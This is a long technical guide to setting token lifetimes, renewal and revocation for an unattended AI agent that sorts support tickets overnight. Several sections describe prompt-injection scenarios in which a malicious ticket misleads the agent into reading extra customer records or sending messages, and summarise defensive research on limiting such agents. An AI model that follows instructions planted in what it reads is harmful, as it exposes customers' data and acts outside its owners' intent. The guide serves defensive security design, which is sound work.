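Synchronizing all the machines to a common time source prevents most of this. An agent depends less on its clock being right if it counts the seconds since it requested the token and compares them with the lifetime in the issuer's reply, instead of relying on the date. The count can be too low if the machine is suspended, because some timers stop too. Inventive HQ's *how to fix oauth token has expired* recommends keeping clocks synchronized on virtual machines and containers that get suspended. After a suspension, the agent should also renew its token before doing anything else.

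### Workers that share a refresh token

The company might split the tickets among four copies of the agent to finish sooner. Copies that use the client secret can each request their own token without conflict. But if the copies share a refresh token that the issuer replaces at every use, one copy's refresh can leave the others with a token that no longer works.

Suppose all four workers start renewing at 02:00 with the same refresh token. Worker A exchanges it and receives a new one. A few milliseconds later, worker B presents the old one. The issuer may reject the request, or it may treat the token as stolen and cancel the whole series, so that none of the four can renew.

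According to the guide *Token refresh race condition*, the typical log pattern is one successful refresh and several `invalid_grant` errors for the same user, milliseconds apart. Aident's *Claude Code MCP Unauthorized* adds that signing in again fixes the problem only until the next time several sessions resume together.

A user report, *OAuth token refresh race condition kills parent session during parallel agent spawns*, describes a similar problem in which a lead Claude Code session sometimes lost its login when it started three or four agents at once. The suggested workaround was to run at most three agents and start them 30 seconds apart. This makes colliding token refreshes less likely but does not fix the race condition.

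Chen's *Fix*, a change to the code of OpenAI's Codex, addresses one cause of these interruptions. A Codex process left running could try to renew with an old refresh token from its memory after another process had saved a newer one to disk. Users saw only repeated messages about a failure to send the request, which look more like a network fault than a token problem. After the change, the process reads the disk first.

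The issuer can make matters worse if it handles simultaneous requests badly. *NEBULA* (Teodori, 2026), a specification for rotating refresh tokens, describes what happens when two requests with the same token arrive together. Both requests find the token unused, and the issuer gives each a valid replacement. The workers keep running, but there are now two separate series of tokens. If one of the requests came from a thief, neither series will ever trigger the reuse alarm.

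Teodori's remedy is for the issuer to check that the old token is still active and mark it as used in a single database operation. Only one request can then succeed, and the other gets a "conflict" error and no token. This preserves reuse detection, but the workers can still be interrupted. If the losing worker retries with the old token, the issuer by default treats that as reuse and cancels the series, so the worker has to load the new token before retrying.

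The simplest prevention is to have one process hold the refresh token and do all the renewing, while the workers ask it for the current access token. If the workers run on several machines and have to share stored credentials, a lock can let one renew at a time. But a lock usually expires in case its holder crashes, so a worker that is only slow may overwrite a newer token after its lock has expired. A conditional write prevents this because it saves the new token only if the stored one has not changed since the worker read it. WorkOS's *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026) favours a conditional write over a lock shared between machines.

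Giving each worker its own sign-in avoids sharing tokens but creates more refresh tokens to guard. Workers that keep their tokens in one file still need to write to it carefully. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude* says older versions of Claude Code could lose refresh tokens when several connected services renewed at once.

### When the issuer's reply is lost

A single agent can also end up with a used refresh token if the connection drops during a refresh. The agent sends its refresh token to the issuer, which marks the token as used and sends back a new pair, but the reply never arrives. The agent now has only the old token. If it retries, as it should after most network failures, the issuer may treat the retry as theft and cancel the series. The log then contains a timeout followed by `invalid_grant`.

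A crash just after the reply arrives has the same result if the agent hasn't saved the new token, so the agent should save it before using it. Restoring an old backup also has this result. OpenAI lists an old credential file among the reasons a Codex login can stop renewing. It warns against restoring the original file at the start of every run, because that discards the tokens Codex has since refreshed.

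An issuer can allow for lost replies by accepting a used refresh token again for a short time. In Teodori's design, this grace period is off by default. When it is on, the issuer accepts the old token only if nobody has used its replacement, and it cancels that replacement before issuing another. Retrying does not extend the grace period.

The grace period weakens theft detection. If a thief presents a copy of the old token before the agent uses the replacement, the issuer gives the thief a working token. The agent's next renewal fails with a "revoked" error, and no theft alarm goes off. Teodori recommends the shortest grace period that clients need and an alert when "revoked" errors increase.

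Shopify seems to let a client retry with a used refresh token for a full hour. A developer who tested its system reports in *Is the 1-hour refresh-token retry window a stable contract* that a used token returned the same new pair of tokens each time within that hour. A token two generations old failed. The long window is convenient for an agent whose machine restarts slowly, but it also gives a thief an hour to use a copied old token. For the ticket agent, which retries within seconds, a window of a minute or two would cover most lost replies.

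Renewing with a client secret or a platform identity avoids the problem because the agent can safely request another access token if one is lost. The lost token stays valid until it expires, but nobody should have it.

### Why teams go back to long-lived keys

Some tools never obtain a refresh token, so they can't renew their access when it expires. In *Cursor does not refresh OAuth tokens for MCP Servers*, a user reports that connections failed about 15 minutes after sign-in, apparently because Cursor had not requested a refresh token. In *MCP server OAuth*, a customer of the video-editing company Descript complains that the company's tokens last eight hours and come without a refresh token, so automated work stops every day until a person signs in through a browser. The customer asks for refresh tokens or a longer-lived access token.

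If the issuer offers only the longer-lived token, many people will take it. An early *Authentication* guide for Clawdbot, an AI agent later renamed OpenClaw, says its login expires about every 24 hours and recommends a token that lasts a year for "a better experience". That spares users a daily sign-in but makes the maximum exposure window about 365 times as long.

GitGuardian says static keys persist because short-lived credentials create more work after a system goes live. Renewal requires caching, careful timing and another service that can fail, and developers have to debug all of it. Some teams keep a longer-lived key in reserve because their renewal is fragile, but that key is exposed to theft even when renewal works.

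Automatic renewal can require a powerful credential. Raille, a developer who adapted Claude Code for automated jobs on GitHub, made each job renew its login when less than an hour remained before it expired. To save the new tokens for the next run, the job needs a GitHub token that can change the repository's stored secrets.

Better warnings would prevent some of these interruptions. An expired Claude Code login produces "Login expired" errors, according to Anthropic's authentication guide. Since November 2026, unattended runs have been able to report the login's end date in their results, and their text output includes a warning starting ten days before that date (Anthropic (2026)). A scheduler could read the date and alert someone during working hours.

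### Stopping or continuing on an old permission

The company needs to decide in advance what happens if the ticket agent's token is about to expire and renewal still isn't working. If the issuer has refused the renewal, the agent should stop. If the agent can't reach the issuer, the permission may still be valid, and the company may be tempted to let services accept the expired token until the agent can reach the issuer again.

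A service that can't reach the issuer can't tell whether an expired token's permission is still valid. Surapani and colleagues list task completion, cancelled workflows, leaked credentials, unusual calls and detected prompt injection among the reasons to revoke an agent's access. Any of these could have happened since the last renewal. If services accepted expired tokens whenever the issuer was unreachable, an attacker could keep using a stolen token by blocking the connection to the issuer.

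Stopping is clearly better for sorting tickets. If the agent handles 1,000 tickets a night, a stop of 69 minutes, as in the AWS example, delays about 140 of them. The agent should save its progress, alert somebody and keep trying to renew its token, so that it can resume without help. If its language model is still available, it could also finish categorizing the tickets it has already downloaded and file the results once it has a new token.

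Stopping can be more dangerous for other tools, such as an agent that controls the cooling in a server room. Its owners could give it a longer-lived token that permits only the cooling controls, or have a simple thermostat take over when the agent stops. Either is safer than accepting expired tokens, because the owners decide in advance how much access to allow and for how long.

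## Controls to combine with expiry

A fast script can copy a customer database before a one-hour token expires, and a misled agent renews its token and continues. Other controls can stop some of this misuse sooner. Some also make the token's lifetime matter less, so an overnight run can use longer-lived tokens without giving a thief more time.

### Tying a token to a key

The IETF has two standards for sender-constrained tokens, which work only together with the program's private key.

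DPoP (RFC 9449) requires a signed statement with each request. The ticket agent creates a key pair and sends the public key when it asks for a token, and the issuer writes a fingerprint of that key into the token. For each later request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks that the statement is recent, matches the request and was signed with the right key. Someone who finds only the token in a log cannot produce that signature.

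Someone who copies both a token and its signed statement can repeat the request for a short time, unless the service keeps track of the identifiers already used. The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so the repeated request could send different content to the same address.

With mutual TLS, which RFC 8705 adapts for OAuth tokens, the agent presents a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection and proves that it has the matching private key. The token contains a fingerprint of that certificate, and the service refuses the token if the connection doesn't use the same certificate. The agent doesn't have to sign each request, but the company has to issue and replace certificates. Any load balancer that ends the encrypted connection must also pass the certificate details to the service.

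Both methods need support from the issuer and from every service the agent calls. Their protection also depends on where the key is stored. If it is in a file beside the token, a thief can take both. A security chip lets the agent sign with a key that no program can read, so a copied eight-hour token is no more useful to an outsider than a 20-minute one. An intruder who stays on the machine can still ask the chip for signatures, and a misled agent will still sign harmful requests.

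In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested a small broker that ties each token to an agent's platform identity. The broker withstood 11 direct attacks, including forged and expired tokens, and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

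An attacker may also get in without the key. Microsoft's Token Protection ties sign-in and refresh tokens to a device, but ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a white paper from a German security company, found that attackers could bypass part of the recommended setup by claiming to use a different kind of device or by switching to an application's web version.

### Revoking tokens when something happens

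Event-driven revocation lets a service that checks tokens offline reject them before they expire. The issuer notifies each service of events such as an administrator disabling an account, and the service then refuses that account's tokens.

Microsoft's version is called continuous access evaluation (CAE). It runs between Entra ID, the company's token issuer, and services such as Exchange and Teams. When a service rejects a token because of an event, it directs the application to request a new one. Entra ID then rechecks the account and can deny the request.

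Microsoft lengthened its tokens when it introduced faster revocation through continuous access evaluation (CAE), which makes CAE a useful test of the rule that shorter lifetimes are safer. Ordinary access tokens last about an hour, while tokens in CAE sessions can last up to 28 hours. Microsoft had tried shorter lifetimes but found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". It says the longer tokens make applications more stable "without affecting security posture". They would also help during an outage. A 28-hour token issued on the afternoon of February's six-hour failure of Azure's token service would have outlasted the failure.

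The security claim holds only if somebody or something detects the theft. In the earlier theft model, with a thief who starts after one minute, a one-hour token that nobody revokes gives the thief 29 minutes on average. A 28-hour token gives the thief less time only if the services refuse it within about 30 minutes of the theft, including the time needed to notice. If nothing triggers revocation, the 28-hour token gives the thief 14 hours on average.

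*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on ERNW's Insinuator blog, reports that testers inspected tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found CAE support in 33. Only seven of those issued the longer-lived tokens. Azure Key Vault and Azure Storage showed no CAE support.

Revocation usually took 10 to 40 seconds in SharePoint and Teams, often up to five minutes in Exchange, and from a few seconds to several minutes in Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft 365 data. These figures are rough because ERNW measured each combination of service and event only three times. Microsoft warns of delays of up to 15 minutes, long enough for the script that reads 600 records a minute to copy all 9,000 customer records.

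An application also has to request a CAE token, and ERNW found that Microsoft's own applications often request ordinary ones. A thief with a refresh token that isn't tied to a device can also request an ordinary access token, which CAE events do not revoke. For user sign-ins, an administrator can keep CAE and restore token lifetimes of 60 to 90 minutes by setting a sign-in frequency. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) also expresses concern about CAE's longer lifetimes.

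### What automated identities get

Continuous access evaluation (CAE) is mostly for human users. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE for programs covers only requests that a company's own applications send to Microsoft Graph, and developers have to opt in. Disabling or deleting the application's identity triggers it, as does a finding that the identity is at high risk. The page does not say that tokens will last longer.

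| Who uses the token | Token lifetime | Revocation through CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Person, in an application that supports CAE | Up to 28 hours | Yes, at services that support it |
| Person, in another application | About 1 hour | No |
| Company's own program, opted in | No extension documented | Microsoft Graph only |
| Program with an Azure managed identity | Cached for around 24 hours | No |

With a managed identity, the platform proves the tool's identity, which makes renewal safer. But Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* says Azure caches the tokens for around 24 hours and offers no way to refresh one early, so an identity removed from a group can keep the group's access for several hours. Microsoft recommends granting permissions directly to the identity when changes have to take effect quickly.

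If the ticket agent read tickets from a mailbox through Microsoft Graph as one of the company's own applications, an administrator who suspected a theft could disable the application or mark it as compromised, using a command described in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Graph would then reject the agent's continuous access evaluation (CAE) tokens. The customer database would still accept the agent's tokens, because outside developers have no public way to add CAE to their own services.

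At night, CAE's location rules may be more useful than its alarms. The agent always runs from the same server, so the company can configure Graph to accept the agent's tokens only from that server's network address. ERNW found that location rules took effect immediately in every test of user tokens, and Microsoft supports them for programs too. A stolen token used from another address would be rejected even if nobody had noticed the theft. The rules would not block an intruder sending requests from the agent's own machine.

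Automatic revocation can also stop legitimate work, because an unattended agent cannot show that an alarm was false. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, a person can answer a challenge with a second factor, but the only response available for an agent using its own identity is to block access. *Continuous Access Evaluation*, from the identity software company SailPoint, warns that long operations fail if a revocation event occurs while they are running. The ticket agent could therefore lose six hours of work to a false alarm at midnight.

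### Revocation that never arrives

A service can also miss a revocation notice. For *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system with eight gateways between an agent and its tools. Two receivers took revocation notices from the issuer, and each passed them on to four of the gateways. The researchers then cut one receiver off from its gateways.

Both receivers confirmed that they had stored the notice, so everything looked normal to the issuer. The four isolated gateways still accepted revoked permissions, and 112 of 225 test calls took effect. Those were exactly the calls the researchers had assigned to those gateways, so the number reflects the test's layout, not how often notices go missing. The test does show that a stored notice is poor evidence of revocation.

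In a repeat of the experiment, a working agent chose its own calls. When revocation reached every gateway, the gateways denied all 31 calls that followed. When one revocation path was cut, the agent made 344 more calls, and 145 of them changed something.

After revoking the ticket agent's access, the company should send a harmless test request to each service and check that it fails. Expiry ends access at any service the company forgets or cannot reach, provided that service's clock is right. This is a good reason to keep token lifetimes moderate even where revocation usually works within a minute.

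### Keeping the token behind a proxy

A proxy between the agent and its services can hold the real token and add it to each request, as Hartman's broker does for services that cannot issue short-lived tokens. A malicious library searching the agent's machine then finds no token to copy.

An agent can still use a token held by a proxy, and so can an intruder on the agent's machine. If the proxy forwards every request, it protects the token but not the customer data. In an emergency, its main advantage is that the company can block the agent in one place. The agent's next request then fails, even if the service checks tokens offline and the token has hours left.

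The proxy has to be the only route to the service, or an intruder can bypass it with another credential. Each request takes an extra step, and the agent stops working if the proxy goes down. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 2.6 microseconds for each authorization decision on a laptop, but in a real deployment the network connection and keeping the proxy running would add far more overhead.

Developers usually have to add this layer themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three frameworks for building agents, running an agent in LangGraph and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None limited an agent's authority by default. The Model Context Protocol is somewhat better because its authorization rules tie each token to one server.

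### Permissions for one task

The ticket agent's token lets it read every customer's record, although it needs only one record for each ticket. The company could instead issue a token for each ticket, with permission only to read the record of the customer who filed it and send that customer one reply. A thief who copied the token would get one record, and an agent misled by a malicious ticket could not read other customers' records.

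At 1,000 tickets a night, the agent would need a new token about every 29 seconds, and an issuer outage would stop it almost at once. A proxy could apply the same limits without new tokens by comparing each request with the open ticket. The proxy should get the open ticket from the ticket system, since a misled agent could name any ticket.

In Dantuluri and Sundi's simulations, a compromised agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions with a shared bearer token, but an average of 1.5 with permissions for only its own task. The simulated tasks needed only one or two actions each, so the result is weak evidence about jobs that are harder to define in advance.

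Even when an agent's permissions are limited, the actions it is allowed to take can be misused. The ticket agent must be able to send replies, and a malicious ticket might supply the address. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) addresses this by checking where the details of a request came from. In its banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The system also refuses the payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read. For the ticket agent, the customer's address in the company's records could count as trusted, but an address in the body of a ticket could not.

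In tests on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of simulated prompt-injection attacks, this reduced successful attacks in every setting. With GPT-5.4, the newer of the two models tested, no attacks succeeded. Protected agents under attack completed their proper tasks at rates within 4.18 percentage points of those of unprotected agents. However, the researchers already knew the benchmarks' tools and tasks when they wrote the rules. A company would have to write its own rules and keep them up to date. A customer who really wanted a reply at a new address would also have to wait for a person.

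The same system can cut off an agent when nobody is present. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score whenever the system refuses a request or flags an abnormal result. By default, the agent loses permission to change anything after two such events in a row and all access after three. A badly written rule could shut down a harmless overnight run just as quickly.

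### Limiting the number of calls

With a call budget, a token stops working after a set number of calls, no matter how quickly the agent makes them. Parakhin compares budgets with expiry by calculating how many calls an agent can still make after the issuer withdraws permission.

With expiry, the maximum number of calls is the call rate times the token's lifetime, as in Parakhin's earlier worst-case figures. With prompt revocation, the time the notice takes to arrive replaces the lifetime in that calculation. With a budget of n calls, the maximum is n however fast the agent runs, because after n calls it has to ask for a new credential and the issuer refuses.

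In Parakhin's main simulation, one agent makes exactly 100 calls per step. The issuer withdraws the agent's permission at step 0, and the revocation notice takes five steps to arrive.

| What ends the agent's access | Calculation | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after 60 steps | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| A check every 23 steps | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Prompt revocation | 100 × 5 | 500 |
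| Budget of 50 calls | 50 | 50 |

Because the model assumes a constant call rate and a full 60-step lifetime remaining when revocation begins, the simulation repeats the multiplication, and all ten runs gave the same figures. If revocation came at a random point in each credential's life, the averages would be about 3,000 calls with expiry and 25 with the budget. The second row also uses a one-step delay. With the scenario's five-step delay, Parakhin's formula would give 2,800.

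A call budget loses its advantage over expiry when agents are slow. In another scenario, agents in a chain of delegation each made a call in about half of the steps, and their tokens had 20 steps left at revocation. They made about 30 unauthorized calls with expiry, 15 with prompt revocation and 32 with a 60-call budget. In a third scenario, agents made 2,951 unauthorized calls with expiry and 16 with a budget, but the tokens lasted 3,000 steps and the simulation ran for only 300, so none could expire.

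Suppose the ticket agent makes three calls per ticket, or 3,000 a night. With a 50-call budget, each token would last about eight minutes and the agent would need 60 a night. Renewing roughly once every 50 calls adds 2% overhead by Parakhin's measure, and a ten-call budget would raise that to 10%. A thief's script reading 600 records a minute would use up 50 calls in five seconds. The agent's next request would then fail earlier than expected, which could trigger an alert.

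A call budget doesn't limit how much harm each call can do. If the database returns 200 records at a time, 45 calls are enough to copy all 9,000 customer records, and deleting a database may take only one call. For the ticket agent, a limit on records read or messages sent would more directly limit the harm the company wants to prevent.

A call limit restricts a thief only if the service or a gateway in front of it does the counting, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's gateway does. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent keeps the count and asks for a new credential when it reaches zero, but a thief using a copied token from another machine would not run that code. If the service runs on ten servers, they need a shared count, or the thief may get 50 calls from each. A shared count adds work to every request and loses some of the speed of offline checks.

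A call budget has the same weakness as expiry against a misled agent, because the issuer grants another 50 calls at each renewal unless someone has withdrawn the agent's permission. A nightly total that renewal does not reset, perhaps 4,000 calls, would stop a misled agent that suddenly started reading far more than usual.

### Effects that continue after expiry

A service may not check the token again before carrying out a scheduled action. For example, an agent might follow instructions in a malicious ticket at 05:55 and schedule a message for 09:00. The agent's token expires at 06:00, but the message still goes out. A mail-forwarding rule would keep running until somebody deleted it, and a new client secret could work for years, like those in the ConnectWise case.

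Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which ending the original access is not enough. Two people, A and B, have each authorized the same remote program to do work. A's work puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. A then cancels. The controlling program receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes A's token and detects that the local process has stopped.

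The remote program can still pick up the message that the queue accepted earlier and turn the reservation into a purchase or some other lasting action, even though all three signs suggest that A's work is over. Shutting down the program would prevent this, but it would also stop B's work, which is still authorized.

In Zhu and Wang's solution, the issuer first stops granting anything new under A's permission. Each service that could still act then blocks work that depends on A and accounts for anything it accepted before the block. Work that B has independently authorized can continue after a fresh check. The system declares A's access finished only when every service has reported. If any service cannot report, the result is "indeterminate", however long the system has waited.

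The researchers tested this with 17 cases on a local system, using real processes but no outside provider. With cancellation alone, late actions went through in both cases. Stopping new permissions without blocking the services also let a late action through. With both steps, the system rejected the late action in both cases, and it did so again after a restart and when an out-of-date process tried to act. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and caught all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered. They analysed token revocation on paper but did not test it for comparison, and the tests don't show how many real services could install such a block.

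A simpler protection is for the service to check again, just before it carries out a delayed action, that the owner still permits it. Checking the original token's validity instead would block a legitimate reply that was queued at 05:55 but not sent until after the token expired at 06:00.

The ticket agent does not need to schedule messages, create forwarding rules or issue credentials, so the company can leave those permissions out. For agents that do need them, the company should record the identifier of every queued job, rule and credential an agent creates, so that whoever revokes its access in the morning can find and cancel them too.

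## Choosing and testing a lifetime

A token lifetime has to fall between two limits. The harm a thief could do with a copied token sets the longest acceptable lifetime, and the agent's need to keep working when a renewal is late sets the shortest. The company can find both limits and settle on a value in seven steps:

1. Confirm that nobody can approve the tool's actions while it runs.
2. List every action the token permits.
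3. Decide how much misuse the company could tolerate, and calculate the longest lifetime that stays within that amount.
4. Calculate the shortest lifetime that survives a late renewal.
5. Check which lifetimes the issuer can set.
6. Choose a value between the two limits, usually near the lower one.
7. Test it before relying on it overnight.

### Approval and permissions

The company should first try to name the person who would answer a request at 3 a.m. If an engineer is on call and the service can hold a risky request until she answers, the requested action is supervised. The ticket agent's actions are unsupervised because nobody is available to answer its requests.

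Jobs that run under a person's login are easy to overlook, and a session limit meant for staff can stop them overnight. Google Workspace's *Set session length for Google Cloud services* advises administrators to exempt programs that cannot sign in again.

The list of permissions should come from the issuer, because a thief can use permissions that the agent never uses. According to GitHub, a program that requests a GitHub App token without naming permissions or repositories gets all those granted to the app. The company can check the permissions in GitHub's response. On AWS, a program can attach a session policy when it requests temporary credentials, which then permit only what both the role and the policy allow.

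The ticket agent's token permits reading and updating tickets, reading customer records and sending replies. Suppose the company worries most about the records.

### The longest tolerable lifetime

The company has 9,000 customers and decides that it could cope with having 300 records stolen. The agent reads about two records a minute, and the company sets the database to limit it to ten. A thief who copies a new token and starts at once could read ten records a minute until the token expires. The longest tolerable lifetime is therefore 300 ÷ 10, or 30 minutes.

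On average a thief would get about half as much, because most stolen tokens are already partway through their lifetimes. But a limit on tolerable harm should hold even when the stolen token is newly issued. The company should also set the lifetime a minute or two below the maximum, because a service whose clock is slow would accept the token for slightly longer.

Without the database limit, a script reading 600 records a minute would pass 300 in half a minute, and no practical lifetime would be short enough. A short lifetime also doesn't help when an action does all its damage in one call. In both cases, the company has to change the permission before it can choose a lifetime.

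### The shortest reliable lifetime

Suppose the ticket agent makes calls that last up to three minutes and has to survive a five-minute issuer outage, and clocks may differ by one minute. In the worst case, the outage begins just as a renewal is due, so the agent has to use its old token for another five minutes. Just before the new token arrives, the agent may start a three-minute call with the old one. A service whose clock is a minute fast will treat the old token as expired a minute early.

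When renewal is due, then, the old token needs 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 minutes left. If the agent replaces each token at half its lifetime T, the requirement is:

T/2 ≥ 9, so T ≥ 18 minutes

A 20-minute token has ten minutes left at renewal, one more than necessary. The agent may well use that extra minute, because the issuer could recover just after a failed attempt, and an agent that waits up to a minute between retries would not find out until the next one.

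If every service checks the token only when a call arrives, the company can leave out the three minutes and lower the minimum to 12 minutes. A call that fetches results page by page, or that passes the token on to another service, needs the full allowance.

An agent that renews after a fraction f of the lifetime needs T to be at least 9/(1 − f) minutes. Renewing at two-thirds of the lifetime raises the minimum to 27 minutes. A company that staggers renewals to spread the load should schedule them all no later than halfway through the lifetime, because a 20-minute token that is 60% used has only eight minutes left, less than the required nine. Software that always renews a fixed time before expiry needs a margin of nine minutes, whatever the lifetime.

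The calculation does not include the length of the run. With 20-minute tokens, an eight-hour run makes 48 token requests and a three-day run makes 432, but each token has to cover the same nine minutes. A longer run will encounter more outages, so the company might decide to plan for a longer outage. The renewal credential must also last until the run ends.

Run length matters again when renewal doesn't work. *GitHub app token expires after 1 hours*, a user's report about Jenkins, a program that automates software builds, describes a scan of an organization's repositories that took more than an hour. The GitHub token expired, and Jenkins carried on without signing in, which limited it to 60 requests an hour. A longer-lived token would have let that scan finish, but a larger scan would have failed in the same way, so the fix is to make renewal work.

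Where possible, a job that waits in a queue should request its first token when it starts, because a token issued earlier may expire before then. WLCG's *Token Lifetime for Queued Scenarios* describes this problem at the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which processes data from the particle collider at CERN. The grid's access tokens last minutes, but transfers can wait in a queue for hours or days. The grid handles millions of jobs and transfers a day, so a program that kept renewing tokens for all the waiting work could overload the issuer.

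### What the platforms allow

A company cannot always set the lifetime it has calculated. GitHub, for example, fixes the lifetime of its app tokens. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* and Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for a service account* describe settings that permit a 20-minute lifetime, and Auth0's *What is the Minimum Number of the Access Token Lifetime?* gives one second as the shortest setting.

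| Token | Default | Possible lifetimes | Can it be 20 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role | 1 hour | 15 minutes to the role's maximum, which an administrator sets between 1 and 12 hours | Yes |
| AWS role, reached from another role | 1 hour | 15 minutes to 1 hour | Yes |
| Google Cloud service account | 1 hour | Up to 1 hour, or up to 12 hours if an organization policy allows it | Yes, through the REST interface |
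| GitHub App installation | 1 hour | 1 hour only | No |
| GitHub Actions job | Until the job ends | Up to 6 hours on GitHub's machines; renewable for up to 24 hours on the company's own | No |

The default lifetime on AWS depends on which call the program makes. Temporary credentials from GetSessionToken last 12 hours by default for an ordinary AWS user and can last up to 36. Programs on AWS's computing services get credentials that AWS renews automatically, and on EC2 servers the role's maximum lifetime doesn't apply to them. An agent on an EC2 server could request a separate 20-minute credential, but an intruder on the server could still take the automatic one. Google Cloud's command-line tool cannot set a lifetime, so a script that uses it gets the default.

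If the ticket database accepted only one-hour tokens, the company could instead cut the rate limit from ten records a minute to five. A thief could again read at most 300 records, and the limit would still be more than twice the agent's normal rate.

An agent can also revoke each old token early. fnox, a tool that gives programs temporary credentials, can revoke a GitHub token before its hour is up, according to its *GitHub App* documentation. If an agent replaced its token every ten minutes and revoked the old one after its last call finished, a stolen token would normally work for no more than about 13 minutes. If the agent crashed before revoking a token, that token would last the full hour.

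GitHub Actions has no good setting for very long jobs. A job on a company's own machine can run for five days, but GitHub stops renewing the job's token after 24 hours and suggests using a personal access token or another method after that. Splitting the job into shorter ones would avoid storing a long-lived token.

For the ticket agent, any lifetime from 18 to just under 30 minutes would work. Twenty minutes is sensible because it covers the planned outage and limits a thief to about 200 records. If the issuer often had outages of seven or eight minutes, 25 would be better.

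### When the limits conflict

Suppose the company also wants the agent to pay refunds of up to $50 each, and the payment service accepts 20 a minute, so a thief could take up to $1,000 a minute. If the company can tolerate losing $5,000, the longest acceptable lifetime is five minutes, but the shortest reliable lifetime is still 18 minutes.

| Remedy | Shortest lifetime | Longest lifetime | Cost |
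|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | The limits conflict |
| Allow only four refunds a minute | 18 minutes | 25 minutes | A rush of refunds takes longer |
| Use a separate refund token that need not survive an outage | About 2 minutes | 5 minutes | Refunds stop during outages |
| Shorten the longest call to ten seconds | About 12 minutes | 5 minutes | The limits still conflict |
| Enforce four refunds a minute at a proxy | 18 minutes | 25 minutes | The company has another service to run |
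| Hold refunds for a clerk | 18 minutes | 30 minutes | Customers wait until morning |

The first two remedies narrow the agent's permissions. A separate refund token can have a shorter lifetime because refunds can wait for the issuer to recover from an outage, while the rest of the ticket sorting continues on a 20-minute token. Without the outage allowance, the refund token has to cover little more than a call of a second or two and the one-minute clock difference, so four minutes would be enough. But an intruder who can renew both tokens gains as much as before, and the company would still need a cap on the nightly refund total to stop a misled agent.

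Shortening calls cannot bring the token lifetime below 12 minutes, because the outage and the clocks alone require that much, but it can still be worth doing for other reasons. Tool calls in the Model Context Protocol used to block the caller until they finished, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes an optional extension that lets the service return a reference to the task instead, and the agent then checks on the task from time to time. Each of those requests can carry a current token. The same revision removed the ability to resume a broken response, so an agent that loses its connection during a long call has to send the call again.

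A proxy is useful mainly when the payment service cannot enforce a suitable limit itself. Hartman notes that a proxy has to understand the format of the requests and responses it handles, so this one would need to recognize a refund and read its amount. The agent would also need a credential for the proxy, and that credential would have the same reliability requirement.

Holding refunds until a clerk approves them is probably the best remedy here. If the agent proposes 40 refunds a night, the clerk can review them in a few minutes, and a thief with the token could only add proposals to the queue. The payment service has to enforce this approval, or a thief could skip the queue. If customers must get their money the same night, the company should use the limit of four refunds a minute instead.

 

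### Published guidance

Twenty minutes is near the bottom of the range in AARC-G081, the guidance from Hardt and colleagues. For tokens that services check offline, it sets a minimum of 15 minutes, a default of one hour and a maximum of six hours. The reasons for the minimum and the default mostly concern people using websites. An hour gives a user time to log in and do something, and 15 minutes matches a typical session.

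The guidance does not cover multi-step delegation, which often involves automation. It also doesn't cover long sessions where the user is present only at the start, unless ordinary refresh tokens can handle them. The guidance is a useful check on the ticket agent's setting, but it can't replace the calculation.

The WLCG token profile is a closer match because it covers batch jobs. It recommends a lifetime of 20 minutes, within a range of five minutes to six hours, and notes that the lifetime determines how long the issuer can be down. The profile gives no calculation for the 20 minutes, so its agreement with the ticket agent's lifetime is partly luck. Fermilab chose three-hour tokens for similar reasons, but also to allow time for staff to step in.

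Current advice for the Model Context Protocol doesn't specify a token lifetime. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says issuers should keep access tokens short-lived and must rotate refresh tokens for programs that cannot keep a secret. The protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* says tokens for access with no user present "typically have shorter lifetimes than user-delegated tokens". For example, a GitHub app's own tokens last one hour, while the expiring tokens it uses on a person's behalf last eight hours, according to GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*.

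Practitioners disagree on how long tokens should last. *Token Lifetime Best Practices* suggests 15 minutes for ordinary user tokens but one to four hours between services. In *Credential Lifecycle for AI Agents*, Gupta suggests five minutes to an hour for most sensitive agents, and never shorter than the workload can tolerate. Five minutes would be too short for the ticket agent, because the token would have two and a half minutes left at renewal and the agent's longest call takes longer than that.

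### Acceptance tests

The company should first confirm that the agent can renew its token. Under the Model Context Protocol, a program must not assume that it will receive a refresh token just because it asked for one. A half-hour trial run is long enough for the first 20-minute token to expire.

| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Send a harmless request with a 20-minute token 23 minutes after issue | Every service returns error 401 |
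| Block the issuer for five minutes, starting when a renewal is due | No request fails, and the agent gets a new token within about a minute of the block ending |
| Withdraw the agent's permission during a run | The issuer refuses the next renewal, and every service refuses the agent within 22 minutes |
| Make four workers renew at the same moment, 100 times | Every worker has a working token after each round, with no `invalid_grant` errors |

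The first test waits three minutes after the token expires because a service's clock may be a minute slow and the service may allow some leeway. WLCG tells services to accept tokens for up to 60 seconds after they expire. If a service allows more, the company should wait longer and count the extra time in its maximum. The Model Context Protocol (2025) requires error 401 in response to an expired token. The test should request private data, since a service might return public data to anyone.

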